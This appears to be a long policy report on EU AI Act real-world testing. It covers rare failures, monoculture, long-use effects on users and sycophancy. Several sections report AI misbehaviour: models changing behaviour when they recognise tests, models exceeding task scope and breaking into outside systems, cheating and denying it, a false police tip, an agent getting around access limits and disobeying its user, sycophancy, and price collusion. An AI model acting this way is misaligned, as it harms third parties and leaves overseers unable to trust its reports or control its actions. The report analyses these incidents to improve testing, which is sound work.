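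Suppose the chatbot gives an answer that makes things worse in one of every 100 weekly cases of suicidal planning. A six-month test with 2,000 people would include about 78 such cases (3 a week for 26 weeks), so the company should expect 0.78 dangerous answers and would have a 54 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Among 800 million users, the same fault would produce 12,000 dangerous answers every week. A test of the same size would include more cases for a depression chatbot, because its patients are at higher risk than the average ChatGPT user, and probably fewer for a homework helper.

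OpenAI warns that its estimates are rough and that the categories overlap. Rare conversations are also hard to detect, because software that catches most of the real cases will raise false alarms too. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the users who are well, it will flag about 20 of the 2,000 each week, along with the one or two who show signs of psychosis. A small test therefore has an advantage with rare faults, because a clinician can read every flagged conversation, whereas 800 million users would produce about 8 million false alarms a week. Even then the answer may be unclear, since the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

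Because such conversations are so rare, OpenAI also tests its models offline on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each topic. An updated version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of answer in 91 per cent of the conversations about suicide, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. The company selected these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the results do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use. A provider could run the same kind of check before any vulnerable person joins its real-world test, but it would find only the faults that someone had anticipated when writing the conversations.

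### Uses that a test leaves out

Article 3(57) limits real-world testing to a system's intended purpose, but people will also use the released system for other purposes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. Even a careful trial in early 2024 would have included few of those conversations, because few people used ChatGPT that way yet.

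People also adapt to a system as they learn how it works. Few of the 2,000 applicants in the Amsterdam firm's test will have encountered the hiring tool before. A year after release, career advisers will be telling clients which phrases raise a CV's ranking, and the tool will be ranking CVs written with that advice. A test on CVs written without it would not show how well the tool handles CVs tailored to it.

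Deliberate misuse is even harder to include in a trial. Someone who wants to abuse a system has little reason to join a test that records their consent and that inspectors can visit without warning. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The attackers disguised their purpose, and Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic had tested its models for this kind of misuse before release, but a small trial can't easily reproduce a well-funded attacker willing to spend weeks on the problem.

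The provider can hire people to attack the system, a practice known as *red teaming*. The requirements for high-risk systems will also oblige providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" when they assess risks. Article 60 does not require the real-world test itself to examine misuse, so an authority that reads only the testing plan may not learn whether anyone has looked for it.

### Many copies at once

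Suppose ten employers each reject 80 per cent of applicants, and their recruiters judge independently. Someone who applies to all ten has an 11 per cent chance of being rejected by every one (0.8 to the tenth power). If all ten employers use the same hiring tool with the same settings and follow its ranking, the tool will probably give this person similar scores each time, and the chance of ten rejections could approach 80 per cent. The real difference is smaller, because recruiters share some prejudices. But no single employer would notice it, and neither would the Amsterdam firm if each applicant in its test applied to only one of the three employers.

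Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that when competing firms adopt the same hiring algorithm, they can make worse hires overall, even though the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgment.

A related problem arises when applicants and employers use the same model. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang found that language models tend to prefer CVs they wrote to CVs written by people, even when the quality is similar. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. The size of this effect in a real labour market depends on how many applicants use that model, and a test before release can't measure how many will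 use it two years later.

The clearest experiment on whole populations of language models is *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli. They wanted to know whether models that interact only in pairs would develop common habits, as people do when they settle on a word for something. They used four models, three from Meta and one from Anthropic, in groups of 24 to 200 copies. Each group played a simple game:

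1. The program picks two copies at random and shows both the same list of names, such as ten letters of the alphabet.
2. Each copy chooses a name without knowing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both gain points. If they differ, both lose points and see what the other chose.
4. Each copy remembers only its own last few rounds. It does not know that it belongs to a group.

At first, different copies in each group used different names. After repeated rounds, nearly every copy in a group used the same name, although no copy could see the group and nobody had told them to agree.

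The second result matters more for testing. Over many repetitions, some names won far more often than others, though each should have won about equally often if they were interchangeable. This happened even in cases where a single copy, asked to choose with no history, showed no preference between the names, so someone testing only one copy would have concluded that the model was unbiased. Thousands of exchanges had probably amplified a slight tendency in how the copies reacted to recent successes and failures.

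In the last part, the experimenters added copies that always used a different name. Once there were enough of these, the rest of the group switched to that name. The number needed varied a good deal with the model and with the name the group had already settled on.

The game differs greatly from a product because the names had no meaning, the copies had almost no memory, and the models are now old. It still shows that a group can have a bias that none of its members has alone. A test with few interacting copies could miss such a bias.

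Behaviour that appears only in wide use may do the most damage in markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The copies kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions changed how high the prices went. A test of one seller without a rival would have shown only a competent pricing program.

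Some evidence comes from real markets, though it concerns older software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if both had adopted an algorithm, and the rise began about a year later. A six-month trial at a single station would have missed this effect because it would have been too short and would have involved only one of the competitors.

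A provider can look for some of these effects by running many copies of the system against each other offline, which requires no human subjects or consent. The simulation's accuracy will depend on its assumptions about how employers and applicants behave, but data from a real-world test could improve those assumptions.

### Models that recognise a test

*Test awareness* is a model's belief, correct or not, that someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, often found it in a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96 per cent of cases.

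A model can consider this possibility and then behave as it would have anyway, so the 96 per cent does not measure how misleading the test results are. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring this. In each audit, an investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing on whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because outsiders can't correct a safety result for a distortion of unknown size.

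Reading a model's output is not a reliable way to tell whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the American think tank IAPS, cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but mentioned its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured a change in behaviour. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2, a sister version of Mythos 5.2, a task that offered an illegitimate shortcut, and the model took it in 34 per cent of runs. When a single line at the start stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative and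 chose the change of wording that seemed most telling, so the usual effect may be smaller. But a provider whose test carried such a label would have underestimated how often Fable 5.2 took the shortcut by a factor of almost five.

Real-world testing may reduce the problem because it removes many of the clues. In a live hiring test, for example, the CVs contain real spelling mistakes and the vacancies exist. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B. The classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones. They also correctly identified current safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that the model already registers these evaluations as artificial. Anthropic made a similar argument in a report on Opus 4.6 quoted by Upstox, citing the model's behaviour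 in pilot deployments as one reason to think that test awareness was not hiding important problems.

Visible supervision can restore the clues that tell a model it is being tested. The hiring tool's instructions might include the test's EU-wide identification number. The fictional applications that the firm plants to check its recruiters might also look invented to the model. An agent whose emails wait in an outbox may have instructions saying that a person will approve each one. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI study, adds that OpenAI's agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. Visible supervision could therefore leave overseers with less reasoning to read.

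The firm can avoid most of these clues. Article 61 requires it to inform the applicants, but not the model, so it can keep consent records, test numbers and monitoring notes in separate systems where none of this text reaches the tool. It can measure any remaining effect by ranking the same archived CVs twice, once with an added line about a test. If the two rankings match, an explicit label probably makes little difference to this tool. A program that only sorts CVs has little scope to behave strategically, whereas an agent that can write to applicants and search the web has much more.

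Test awareness can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 an earlier model, Mythos 5, acted against real people outside its task during one of AISI's own security tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when the situation was recreated in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model believed that nothing was real. In a test under Article 60, this also puts the subjects at risk, because a model that mistakes job applicants for fictional characters may treat them carelessly. The safest precaution is to limit what the model can do during the test.

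Newer Claude models have behaved better than Mythos 5 in similar tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains this. Data from ordinary use, where the model has no particular reason to suspect a test, would help decide between the two explanations.

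### A large trial that measured the wrong thing

In an *A/B test*, a company gives a new version of its product to a random group of users, leaves the others on the old version and compares the results. Because the participants are ordinary customers, the test largely avoids volunteer bias and artificial prompts, and it can be very large. OpenAI ran one before it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, in April 2025, but still had to withdraw the update within days.

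The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*. A sycophantic model tries to please the user, for example by flattering them, confirming their doubts or encouraging an impulsive decision.

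OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before release:

- **Offline evaluations**, in which the model answers prepared questions, generally looked good. None of those that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.
- **The A/B test** seemed to show that the small share of users who tried the new version liked it.
- **Expert testers**, who spend time talking to each new model, did not report sycophancy as such. Some worried about changes in tone and style, and some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

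The company had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's unease, and it chose the numbers.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as it should. Late that night it changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect |
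| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI noticed the fault quickly, but by then everyone who used the model had received the update.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because the test measured approval and flattery wins approval. Ten times as many users would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked the new version and more confidence in the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum that reproduces part of the statement, includes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, but this fault affected people who were asking for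 help.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results are good. It also added tests for sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give early feedback. The first promise is the most valuable, because the testers' doubts were the only evidence that correctly indicated a problem. It is also the hardest to keep, because someone has to hold back a popular product when a few colleagues dislike its tone. The alpha phase should produce written comments, which are more informative than a thumbs-up, but the users who volunteer for it will not be typical.

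The same mistake is easy to make in a test under Article 60. If the Amsterdam firm judged its tool by how satisfied the recruiters were, a tool that confirmed their existing preferences would do very well. The firm's plan avoids this by comparing rejection rates for different groups. Before approving any plan, an authority could ask the provider which result would persuade it not to release the system, because if the provider can't name one, the system probably can't fail the test.

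### Faults that small tests caught

Small tests are good for finding frequent faults. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of the July 2026 test, Mythos 5 took actions that exceeded the scope of its task and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, even ten runs would have had about a 90 per cent chance of revealing the fault. The same month, Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reported that all five leading models AISI tested had cheated on security tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

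These results also weaken the argument that test awareness makes testing useless. The models misbehaved during evaluation despite any test awareness they had. A provider should take a bad result seriously and be more cautious about a good one, because a model has more reason to hide a fault than to invent one.

Internal use can also reveal faults. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic described unintended actions that its models had taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and work inside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the real-world impact as minimal. The company could learn of these faults without an outside customer being harmed first, which is a strong argument for developers to use their own products extensively before selling them.

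In an automated test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented eyewitness account of an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form. The police system marked the message as spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Clear evidence of a fault had gone unread for 72 days, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

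A search of transcripts can easily miss a serious incident. After Anthropic discovered that some of its security tests had accidentally been given internet access, it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems without permission. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company found only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Few providers could afford a search that large, but a test with 2,000 job applicants would need a far smaller one.

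Delays like these would not necessarily break the AI Act's reporting deadlines, which start only once the provider is aware of an incident. When an authority approves a test, it could close this gap by requiring the provider to check the logs every week and name the person who checks them.

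## Behaviour that appears only over long use

A provider that reads its logs every week can still miss a fault that takes longer to develop than the test lasts. Whether six months is enough depends on which of three clocks the fault follows:

- the length of one conversation or task, which may be minutes or, for an agent, days
- the months or years for which one person uses the system
- the life of the system, which keeps changing as its developer updates it and as it stores more about its users

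A chatbot for depression might give good answers in the first hour of a conversation and bad ones in the third. It might answer well throughout and still leave a patient dependent on it after five months. Both problems might also be absent during the test and appear after an update the following year.

### Long conversations and repeated tasks

Language models do worse when people give them information bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, the model has to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. The simulated user first asks only when he will be ready, and later mentions how fast he makes snowballs and how fast they melt.

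Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39 per cent when models received a task in pieces over several messages. Models that got all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording of the tasks explains little of the fall. The models' best attempts were only 16 per cent worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. Models often guessed at a full answer before they had all the facts, then relied too heavily on that guess. Laban's team repeated the tests in February 2026 on models from GPT-5 onwards and still found a fall of 33 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

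This fall appears as soon as a task takes two messages, so even a one-day test could find it. Errors that build up over many steps are harder to predict from a short trial. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on editing real documents from 52 professional fields. The models made each edit and then reversed it, for example by splitting a ledger by type of expense and then merging it again, so a perfect model would return the original file. After 20 edits, the three best models had damaged a quarter of the content on average. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had both kept about 91 per cent of the content after two edits, but after 20, GPT-5 had kept 48 per cent and Kimi 64 per cent. Each edit took place in a new session, so the errors built up in the file, and starting a new chat would not have removed them.

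Newer models may do better, and some tasks already cause little trouble. For example, 17 of the 19 models edited Python code without loss. The decline in conversations also seems fixable. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to models misreading what the user wants rather than to a lack of ability. That would help explain why Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, could train small models to recover 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance. A provider that measures the problem therefore has a good chance of reducing it.

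Safeguards can also weaken over a conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that they "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have blocked. According to The Decoder, OpenAI estimated two months later that an updated version of GPT-5 was over 95 per cent reliable in longer, more difficult conversations.

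A more recent experiment suggests that such figures depend on how plainly the simulated user expresses distress. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, wrote an ordinary 21-message conversation in which a young person asks for help with things like cooking pasta or replying to a friend. They added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as poor sleep and withdrawal from friends, either all in the last message or one in every fifth message. Two mental health support workers decided how strongly the assistant should respond in each case, from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside. They expected almost the same response whether the signs came together or apart.

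| Model | Replies that met the standard when the signs came together | Replies that met it when the signs were spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The models could score low even when they suggested some kind of support. GPT-5.5 did so in 71 per cent of the spread-out conversations, but the support workers usually wanted something firmer. Another Anthropic model graded the replies and might have favoured the two Claude models, although its grades agreed closely with one researcher's blind check of 80 replies. Peart and colleagues tested the models without the extra safety features that products such as ChatGPT add. Still, the comparison within each model is fair, and the drop for four of the six is very large.

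A six-month test is long enough to reveal faults that appear only late in a conversation, since a conversation lasts hours at most, but it may miss them if its subjects only chat briefly. If one conversation in 1,000 runs past 100 messages, a fault that occurs only in those conversations will barely change the average failure rate across all conversations. The provider should report failures by length of conversation and recruit some people who talk for hours. It can't rely on the opening messages. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations (2026)* found that safe behaviour in a model's first reply does not reliably predict its behaviour later on.

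### Agents that run for hours or days

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems that appeared when the company's staff began to use a model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a technical barrier, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a way around the limits on its internet access, then published its results on a public site although its user had told it to post them only internally. OpenAI's pre-release tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, retrained the model and then let a limited group use it again.

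OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them on this skill helped. It also found that steps that each looked acceptable could add up to something nobody would have approved. An agent version of the Amsterdam firm's hiring tool might open applicants' public profiles, note their graduation years, and later rank "recent experience" highly. A recruiter who approved each step separately could miss that the agent was screening people by age.

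OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the actions they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI already knew about these cases, so the monitor may do less well on new ones.

A six-month test is long enough for such an agent, but may include too few complete runs. Suppose the hiring agent manages each vacancy for three weeks, and 20 recruiters each use it for one vacancy at a time. They would finish about 160 runs in six months. By the rule of three, 160 runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 2 per cent. The firm could add many more runs in simulation, where the agent need not wait days for an applicant to reply. It should also let some real runs last as long as customers' runs will,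 because a monitor tested on one-hour runs may not work on three weeks of logs.

### Months of use: what the trials found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of how repeated chatbot use affects people. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups for four weeks. Each group used one version of ChatGPT (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) for one kind of conversation (personal, impersonal or free choice). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down.

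According to the revised paper of October 2025, the assigned version and kind of conversation had no significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in. Lonely people may chat more, so this does not show that heavy use harmed them. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether people were better or worse off after a month of ChatGPT than they would have been without it.

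In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of an open model from Meta to make five versions, ranging in manner from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They asked 2,028 British adults to each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the study's final questions a month later.

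In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. But people grew more attached. They felt sadder when conversations with the friendlier versions ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. A company relying on first-day ratings would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the friendlier chatbot a month later and learned little about how attached they would become.

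Other short trials have mixed results:

- Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, followed 183 people and found that 21 days with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships.
- *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying (2026)* describes a three-week trial with 1,400 adults, some of whom used no AI. Those who received a deliberately flattering chatbot became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, as Peart and colleagues summarise the result.
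- First-year students who texted every day with a chatbot designed as an "ideal friend" became no less lonely, Fortune (2026) reports.
- De Freitas and colleagues (2026) found that companion chatbots did reduce loneliness, in experiments lasting up to a week.

These results are compatible if a chatbot comforts people at the time and changes little in the rest of their lives. But none of the trials lasted longer than about a month.

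### Studies that lasted a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who began using chatbots more for company felt more emotionally isolated four months later, and people who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). Chatbot use did not predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

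*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters and companions, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive use reported lower well-being, which the paper attributes mostly to their spending less time with other people in person. But the second survey measured use, well-being and time with others at the same point, so it can't show which came first. Unhappy people may withdraw from their friends and talk to a chatbot instead.

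Only 37 per cent of the study's participants returned, and the most intensive users, who matter most here, were less likely to return than the others. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully make up for the missing participants.

The effect was small on average. The coefficients that Zhang and colleagues report imply that well-being was about 0.08 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation in intensity of use. To detect a difference that small reliably, a company would need about 2,500 people in each group at the end of its test, and would have to recruit about 6,700 per group if it lost participants as quickly as this study did. A few people may also be doing very badly even when the average effect is small, so the company should look at the worst-off patients separately.

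A person's own skills may change faster. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients during the three months before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent during the three months after. The clinics did not assign patients at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a six-month test is long enough to detect it, provided that users sometimes work without the system. The Amsterdam firm's recruiters already do this for half of all applications. The firm could check whether they spot planted errors in unranked applications as often in August as in March.

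### Designing a test for slow effects on users

Users' attachment to an AI system seems to develop within weeks, so a six-month test can measure it. Changes in loneliness are harder to measure because they may take longer to appear. If they take four months, only people who join in the first eight weeks of a six-month test will show them, so a twelve-month test is much better. Neither test can detect what happens in a person's third year of use.

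A provider needs a comparison group whatever the length of the test. The company with the depression chatbot could give it to half its patients at once and put the others on a waiting list with their usual care. To learn about heavy use, it could randomly limit some patients to 20 minutes a day, with exceptions for anyone in crisis. This would fairly compare heavier and lighter use without encouraging anyone to use the chatbot more. If the limited group ended up less lonely, heavy use would be a likely cause of loneliness and not merely a sign of it.

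The company should enrol additional heavy users, since they are the most exposed and the most likely to drop out. It should also question everyone again six and twelve months after the test. Some patients will feel worse when they lose the chatbot but then recover, while others may go on avoiding friends, and a questionnaire on the last day can't distinguish them. Kirk and colleagues kept 89 per cent of their participants over four weeks of daily sessions, so good retention is possible, at least over a short period.

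### Delusions and self-harm

The most serious claims about long use concern people who became delusional or killed themselves after months of conversation with a chatbot. US lawsuits against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI allege that their products reinforced delusions, encouraged dependence or contributed to deaths. In August 2025, the parents of a California 16-year-old filed a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, as Peart and colleagues recount. Five months later, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with several families whose teenage children had killed themselves. A settlement does not establish that the product caused a death, and chat records cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

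In a Mental Health UK survey of 2,000 adults, cited by Peart and colleagues, 37 per cent had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Among these users, 20 per cent said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis, 11 per cent had received harmful information about suicide, and 9 per cent said chatbot use had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. People in distress may misjudge what caused or relieved it, so these figures do not measure how often chatbots cause or prevent harm.

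There is better evidence that chatbots tend to agree with users, which could make delusions worse. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 widely used models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving others. Someone who is beginning to believe that strangers are following them needs a listener who will gently question this. A chatbot that agrees every evening for two months could do serious harm, though how often this happens is unknown.

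A six-month test is unlikely to show whether a chatbot contributes to psychosis. Cases would be few, the most vulnerable people might not volunteer, and no ethics committee should let researchers expose people at risk of psychosis to a flattering chatbot. A clinician could still interview subjects every month and read their messages in sequence, since a belief that grows over eight weeks may look harmless on any single day. Hospitals could investigate causes by comparing, with everyone's permission, the chat histories of people admitted with a first episode of psychosis with those of similar people who stayed well. Even then, researchers would have to separate conversations that preceded the illness from those that were an early symptom of it.

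### When the system changes after the test

Memory can change a chatbot's behaviour even if its developer never changes the model. The system saves notes about earlier conversations and adds some of them to the text that the model processes before it replies, so two patients who type the same question can get different answers. A six-month test does not show how the chatbot behaves for someone who has used it for two years.

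A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations may matter less than it seems. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that could use their earlier conversations and others one that could not, and found no difference in how engaging, likeable or helpful participants rated the chatbots. But they tested one model for four weeks and measured people's ratings, so a larger store of notes could still affect the safety of a chatbot's replies.

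ChatGPT is a documented example of a released product whose behaviour changes with memory. A request that looks innocent in one chat can be alarming to someone who knows what the user wrote in another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced *safety summaries*, short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only in serious cases. In OpenAI's tests over several conversations, the update improved the rate of safe responses by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so outsiders can't tell how often ChatGPT still fails to respond safely.

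A trial of ChatGPT that ended in April 2026 would have tested a product without this protection. The notes also bring a new risk, because an error in one can affect later conversations. Their average score for factual accuracy was 4.34 out of 5, so some do contain errors. The change seems to have made the product safer overall, but updates can also make a product less safe, as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o did within days.

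An update can harm users even when the new version is no less safe. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role play from its chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues (2024) found that many users felt their companion had become somebody else, and that some grieved for it. A test of one fixed version would not reveal harm caused by the change itself.

The group of people using a product also changes over time. About a quarter of those who answered the second survey of Character.AI users had stopped using the chatbot, and those who had used it most intensively at the start were the most likely to have continued. The people still using a product after a year may therefore be more attached to it than those in its first trial were. Zhang and colleagues also could not tell whether Character.AI had changed its models or rules during their study, so an unnoticed update may have affected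 some of their results.

A test, however long, cannot cover updates developed after it ends. The provider can prepare for them by keeping a fixed set of difficult conversations from the test and running every new version on them before release. It should use both empty accounts and accounts with a long history. After release, it could invite a few hundred long-term users to answer the same questionnaire every few months, and compare their answers before and after each update.

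### How far simulation can replace waiting

Simulation works best when the delay comes from text building up rather than from the user changing, and in those cases it can replace most of the waiting. A provider can run a conversation of 1,000 messages overnight. It can also write two years of notes about an invented patient, load them into a new account and see how the chatbot responds to a question about stopping a medicine. It can then repeat the test with notes that show growing dependence to find out whether memory makes the chatbot more cautious or more compliant.

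Researchers already use simulated patients to test how models behave over long conversations. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes 150 such tests on three models, with conversations of up to 20 rounds, to check whether the models' limits on mental health advice weaken under pressure. But a lonely user may go through 20 rounds in a single evening, so providers need to test much longer conversations.

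The main weakness of these tests is their simulated users. Laban and colleagues think their simulation probably understates the real decline, since the simulated users never change their minds or wander off the subject. The users in the safeguarding experiment followed a fixed script, so they kept talking about dinner even when a chatbot asked how they were. *Beyond Simulations (2026)*, which examined 20,000 real conversations, argues that small sets of invented prompts can miss rare but serious failures, partly because real people express distress more indirectly than the prompts do.

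A simulation cannot show how a person changes over a year. A language model that plays a patient can be told to become dependent by the sixth month, but then whoever wrote that instruction has decided the result. The result is not evidence that real patients would become dependent or stop seeing their friends.

Providers can at least check how accurate their simulations are. With patients' permission, the depression chatbot company could use the first three months of their conversations to simulate the next three, then compare the simulation with what the patients wrote and how they felt. If the simulation fails to predict month six, the company has no reason to trust its predictions for year two. The company could use a simulation that does well to choose what to look for in a longer study, perhaps in a sandbox where the authority has waived the six-month limit.

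## What covers general-purpose models before and after release

The company with the depression chatbot can apply for a live test because its product has a medical purpose. OpenAI could not use Article 60 to test ChatGPT in the same way, although many more people with depression probably talk to ChatGPT. The testing rules cover products with a defined and sensitive use, while the general-purpose models they are built on fall under other rules with different aims.

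### Why the testing rules fit these models badly

A real-world testing plan has to describe who will use the system and what for. The Amsterdam firm can do this because its tool only ranks CVs. A general-purpose model can write code, explain tax law and comfort the bereaved, among other things. Its developer could describe only a few of its uses, and the test would leave out the rest.

The legal purpose of a live test also does not suit a general-purpose model. A live test is meant to gather data and verify that a system meets the Act's requirements. For cars and machinery, the European Union's amending regulation identifies those requirements as Articles 8 to 15, which cover matters such as data quality and human oversight. Those articles apply to high-risk systems and set no standard for a model by itself, so there would be no requirements to test the model against.

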